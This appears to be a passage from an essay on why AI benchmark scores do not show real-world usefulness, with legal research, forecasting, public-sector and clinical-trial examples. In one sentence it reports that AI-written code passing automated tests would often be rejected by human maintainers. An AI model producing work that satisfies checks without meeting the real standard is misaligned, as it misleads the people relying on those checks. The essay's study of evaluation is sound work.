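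LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which sell legal research software, made a similar inference. They predicted what their tools would write from how they had built them, and published no measurements to support the prediction. The tools look up sources in a legal database before a language model writes the answer. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said the method avoided hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) then tested both companies' tools with a preregistered method. The tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Reynolds adds that Thomson Reuters's tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of queries. The products have changed since, so these rates are weak evidence about current versions.

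A chain can also fail when both studies cover the same systems and requests. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of invented citations but only 25 per cent of missing cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a missing case | 80 | 20 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 20 | 140 |
| All defective drafts | 100 | 160 |
| Defects left, predicted from the average catch rate | 32 | 51 |
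| Defects actually left | 61 | 22 |

A benchmark that correctly predicts defects in drafts ranks A first, and a study of the reviewers correctly finds that they catch 68 per cent of defects on average. A's final memos are nevertheless almost three times as likely to be defective, so a reader who combined the two findings would wrongly expect them to be better.

Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether its draft is defective, and $Z$ whether the final memo is. The prediction requires

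$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B)$$

The reviewer study supplies $P(Z \mid D)$, which can replace $P(Z \mid D, B)$ if the benchmark score doesn't help predict the final memo once $D$ is known. That condition fails here because most of A's defects are the kind reviewers miss. Recording the type of each defect would fix the prediction, but only if whoever ran the first study kept that information.

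### Checking each join

Reynolds's remedy is to describe the starting point and conclusion of every inference by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If one study's conclusion doesn't match the next study's starting point, someone has to supply evidence that justifies moving from one to the other. If they do match, the evaluator checks that the studies' assumptions are compatible, carries the uncertainty forward, and accounts for any data the studies share.

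In a hypothetical case, a developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model, and an employment law group in Ontario is considering a product built on that model. The product would draft one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed worker should get.

| | Developer's benchmark | Firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | Model, legal database, instructions and a lawyer's review |
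| Population | Written test questions | Requests from the firm's lawyers |
| Conditions | Relevant texts supplied | The product searches for them |
| Outcome | Answer matches the reference | Defect left in the final memo |
| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

All five differ, so the firm runs its own test on 200 past requests of each type. Before the product drafts the memos, two lawyers list the authorities that each one must cite. Scorers then count defects before and after review. The firm decides in advance to accept a use only if no final memo cites a source that can't be found and the firm can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of final memos are defective. It also repeats the test with irrelevant cases placed near the top of the search results.

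| Request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

Reynolds made up these results to show how the audit works. One extra defective memo is enough to change a result from "supported" to "unresolved", because with 2 defects in 200 the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.11 per cent. The firm could reasonably use the product for termination clauses, with full review, until the supplier changes the model or the database.

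This conclusion comes from the firm's local test and doesn't depend on the developer's benchmark score, although the firm might have used that score to decide which product to try. Because the firm tested only one product on the 400 requests, it can't tell from the results whether a higher score would have meant fewer defects. To find out, it would have to test several products on the same requests.

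The audit could be criticized as nothing new, because Kane's account of validity already requires a complete and coherent argument from score to use. Kane also warned that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework has room for every assumption in the audit, but replies that the warning applies only to inferences that form a chain. When a developer, a university and a law firm each produce one piece of evidence, nobody may have checked that the inferences connect. This reply is fair, and it makes the audit a practical aid more than a new theory. Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has compared evaluators who use the audit with evaluators who don't, so whether it helps in practice is unknown. An evaluator could also keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes.

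### When some mistakes cost more than others

An accurate system can be less useful than an inaccurate one. This concern underlies consequential validity, which Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate with the weather-forecasting benchmark WeatherBench. An official might want to use its ranking to choose a model for planning a region's energy supply.

Suppose a grid operator relies on forecasts of solar power. If a forecast is too high, the operator has to buy replacement power at short notice for \$100 per megawatt. If it is too low, the operator has paid \$10 per megawatt for reserves it did not need. Forecast A is always too low, by 2 megawatts on half the days and 18 on the others. Forecast B is 6 megawatts too high on half the days and 6 too low on the others.

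| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10 MW | 6 MW |
| Average daily cost, forecast used as it stands | \$100 | \$330 |
| Average daily cost, forecast adjusted for known errors | \$80 | \$60 |

B is more accurate than A, but using it without adjustment costs more than three times as much. An operator who knows how B's errors are spread can subtract 6 megawatts from every forecast so that none is too high. B then costs \$60 a day, which makes it more useful than A, whose cost falls only to \$80 with the best fixed adjustment.

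WeatherBench's standard scores do not weigh errors by how much they matter to a particular user. Among the models it compares, GraphCast gives no estimate of uncertainty, though GenCast does. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out that WeatherBench supplies past weather data that physical models have already processed, whereas a working forecaster may have noisier or less complete data. They add that the benchmark tests forecasts only at a fairly coarse resolution and doesn't record how long a model takes to produce one.

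They conclude that the scores don't directly measure usefulness, but that users can add scoring rules to suit their own needs. That seems right, though it means giving up a single ranking, because a farmer and a grid operator who each weigh errors by what those errors cost them may prefer different models.

### What a public body needs to know

In a later version of their paper, Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a score should guide a decision only if the resulting rule is fair across groups and has no harmful systemic effects. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for benchmarks that could help a public body assess issues like these. They derived six criteria from research on public administration. A benchmark's tasks should be meaningful on their own, realistic, specific to the public sector, and linked into a process in which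 later tasks depend on earlier ones. The benchmark should also report the cost of running each system and whether the system performs equally well for different groups.

The emphasis on whole processes comes partly from past failures. Reviews of automated welfare systems in the Netherlands and Michigan often blame these failures on too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A benefit benchmark that starts from a complete file and ends with "award" or "refuse" also omits those steps, such as asking the claimant for a missing letter and explaining a refusal.

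Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to screen more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. No benchmark met all six criteria. Cost appeared in 20.7 per cent of papers, fairness in 1.9 per cent, and neither in 77.6 per cent. Only one paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested a process relevant to the public sector.

Some of these counts are uncertain. The model's labels agreed poorly with the researchers' on whether a benchmark tested a process (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the model applied that label about three times as often. Its labels for relevance to the public sector were stricter than the researchers', so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The main finding is more certain because it would hold even if every benchmark were realistic and relevant, as long as almost none reported both cost and fairness.

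A benchmark that fails some of the criteria can still be informative, and Rystrøm and colleagues suggest treating each unmet criterion as a limit on what the score supports. Some gaps are easier to fill than others. An agency can learn a system's cost from a few weeks' bills, but to find out whether the system makes more mistakes on claims from people who write poor English, it would need many such claims with reliable answers.

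### One model, several products

Tests of alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour fits what its users and the people responsible for it want, face the same difficulty. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a system in use as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory, search and the user's screen, and $C$ is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises them. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. No test of the model alone can tell the two systems apart.

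Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders score what each of 16 benchmarks measures. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions or uncertainty. Only τ-bench, the set of customer service tasks, even partly measured the user's control over how the system reaches an answer. An official who has to approve a drafted refusal needs both help checking it and control over how the system reaches it.

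An experiment with 180 conversations tested whether the missing measurements matter. When instructions told the model to help users check its answers, Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33 whatever the instructions. A buyer therefore can't assume that instructions which worked with one model will work with another.

Critics might object that laboratories can cheaply repeat and compare only tests of models. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparison matters and propose testing every model in the same fixed surroundings. Critics might also object that companies already monitor their products in use. The researchers answer that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not whether users can check its output.

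The formula supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. Testing a model alone cannot show for certain how a product will behave, but it can provide evidence. A model that invents drug doses under every set of instructions anyone has tried will probably do so in a hospital too. The experiment also varied only the instructions, so its conditions still differed from those in a working institution.

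### A trial in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Medicine provides one of the few direct comparisons between a system's test results and what happened when an institution used it. On written cases, language models have matched or outperformed clinicians at some diagnostic tasks. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether this ability helps patients. They worked with Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool that checks their notes and warns of possible mistakes. The tool used GPT-4o, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

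The officers who had the tool wrote better notes, and experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (95 per cent confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The trial therefore did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure, but it did not rule out a useful reduction either.

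Part of the explanation may be that officers often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered 918 of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Patients cannot benefit from good advice that officers ignore, and a benchmark of the advice would not measure how often that happens.

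Better notes may also be a poor sign of better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar tool at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could then revise it after reading a language model's comments. University doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors at the clinics, who had examined the same patients and did not know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. A reader of the notes can judge only what the health worker wrote down, while a doctor who has seen the patient may know that the notes omit an important symptom.

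The clinic doctors' opinions are an imperfect standard, since another doctor might have chosen a different treatment. But laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections also did not show that the health workers detected more illness in their revised plans. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but their review was a weak filter because they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

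### Benchmarks, pilots and trials

| | Benchmark | Monitored pilot | Randomised field trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each new system once the benchmark exists | Staff time to check and record the work | High, with many participants and long follow-up |
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Often a year or more |
| Comparability | Many systems on the same cases | One or two systems in one office | Usually one system against normal practice |
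| What it can show | How often answers match the labels | Errors, corrections, delays and incidents in real work | Whether using the system changed outcomes |

Trials are expensive mainly because rare outcomes require many patients. The Kenyan tool cost about four US cents per patient to run. But a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent, and more after allowing for similarities among patients of the same officer. Epocrates, a medical reference service, likewise reports that detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

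Trials are also slow compared with how fast models change. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its benchmark for health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. Nobody can tell from a trial of GPT-4o how much this gain would help patients in Nairobi.

Reynolds suggests starting a pilot with a shadow phase, in which the system works alongside staff but does not determine what they send out. A benefits agency could have the system draft decisions for three months while officials decide as usual, then examine the cases where the drafts differ from the officials' decisions. The shadow phase would reveal missing documents, odd requests and slow searches that no benchmark contains. It would not show whether officials become careless once they rely on the drafts, because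 they would not yet be relying on them.

Live use with monitoring can show that, but it exposes claimants to the system's mistakes. It also needs careful records, which the schools in Wisconsin's early-warning scheme did not keep. Randomly choosing which offices start first would help separate the system's effects from changes in the caseload, and has little downside if the agency can't equip them all at once.

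When a supplier updates the model, the agency can reuse its sample of claims, its scoring rules and its list of known problems, but it needs new results for whatever the update could have changed. If the supplier will not say what has changed, the agency has to retest more or restrict its use of the model further.

### When a ranking is enough

Many benchmark builders would say that this is too much to require of them, because they only need to rank methods, as the engineers who used ImageNet did. No developer could run a clinical trial for each of the hundred model versions it tries in a month.

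The defence is sound when the developer is choosing what to work on next and someone will test the result again before anyone depends on it. It also covers a buyer drawing up a shortlist. An agency with 20 products to consider and money to pilot three can reasonably take the top three from a relevant benchmark. If the ranking is wrong, the agency may overlook a better product, but its claimants are not at risk, because it can still reject all three after the pilot.

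A ranking is not enough to decide whether to use any system at all, because some system always comes first, even if all of them make too many mistakes. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automated tests, and no ranking by test results would have revealed that.

A benchmark can even rank systems in the wrong order for a particular use. Reynolds cites a study by Jung and others that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires about sexism and racism. On both subjects, the ranking ran opposite to one based on the models' behavior in related tasks. An average can also hide changes that matter to a buyer. In other results Reynolds discusses, adding irrelevant text to test questions typically changed a model's overall score by less than 1 percentage point, but it changed scores on individual questions by nearly 7 points on average,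 some up and some down. A developer can ignore changes that cancel out, but a law firm whose searches often return irrelevant cases needs to know which questions got worse.
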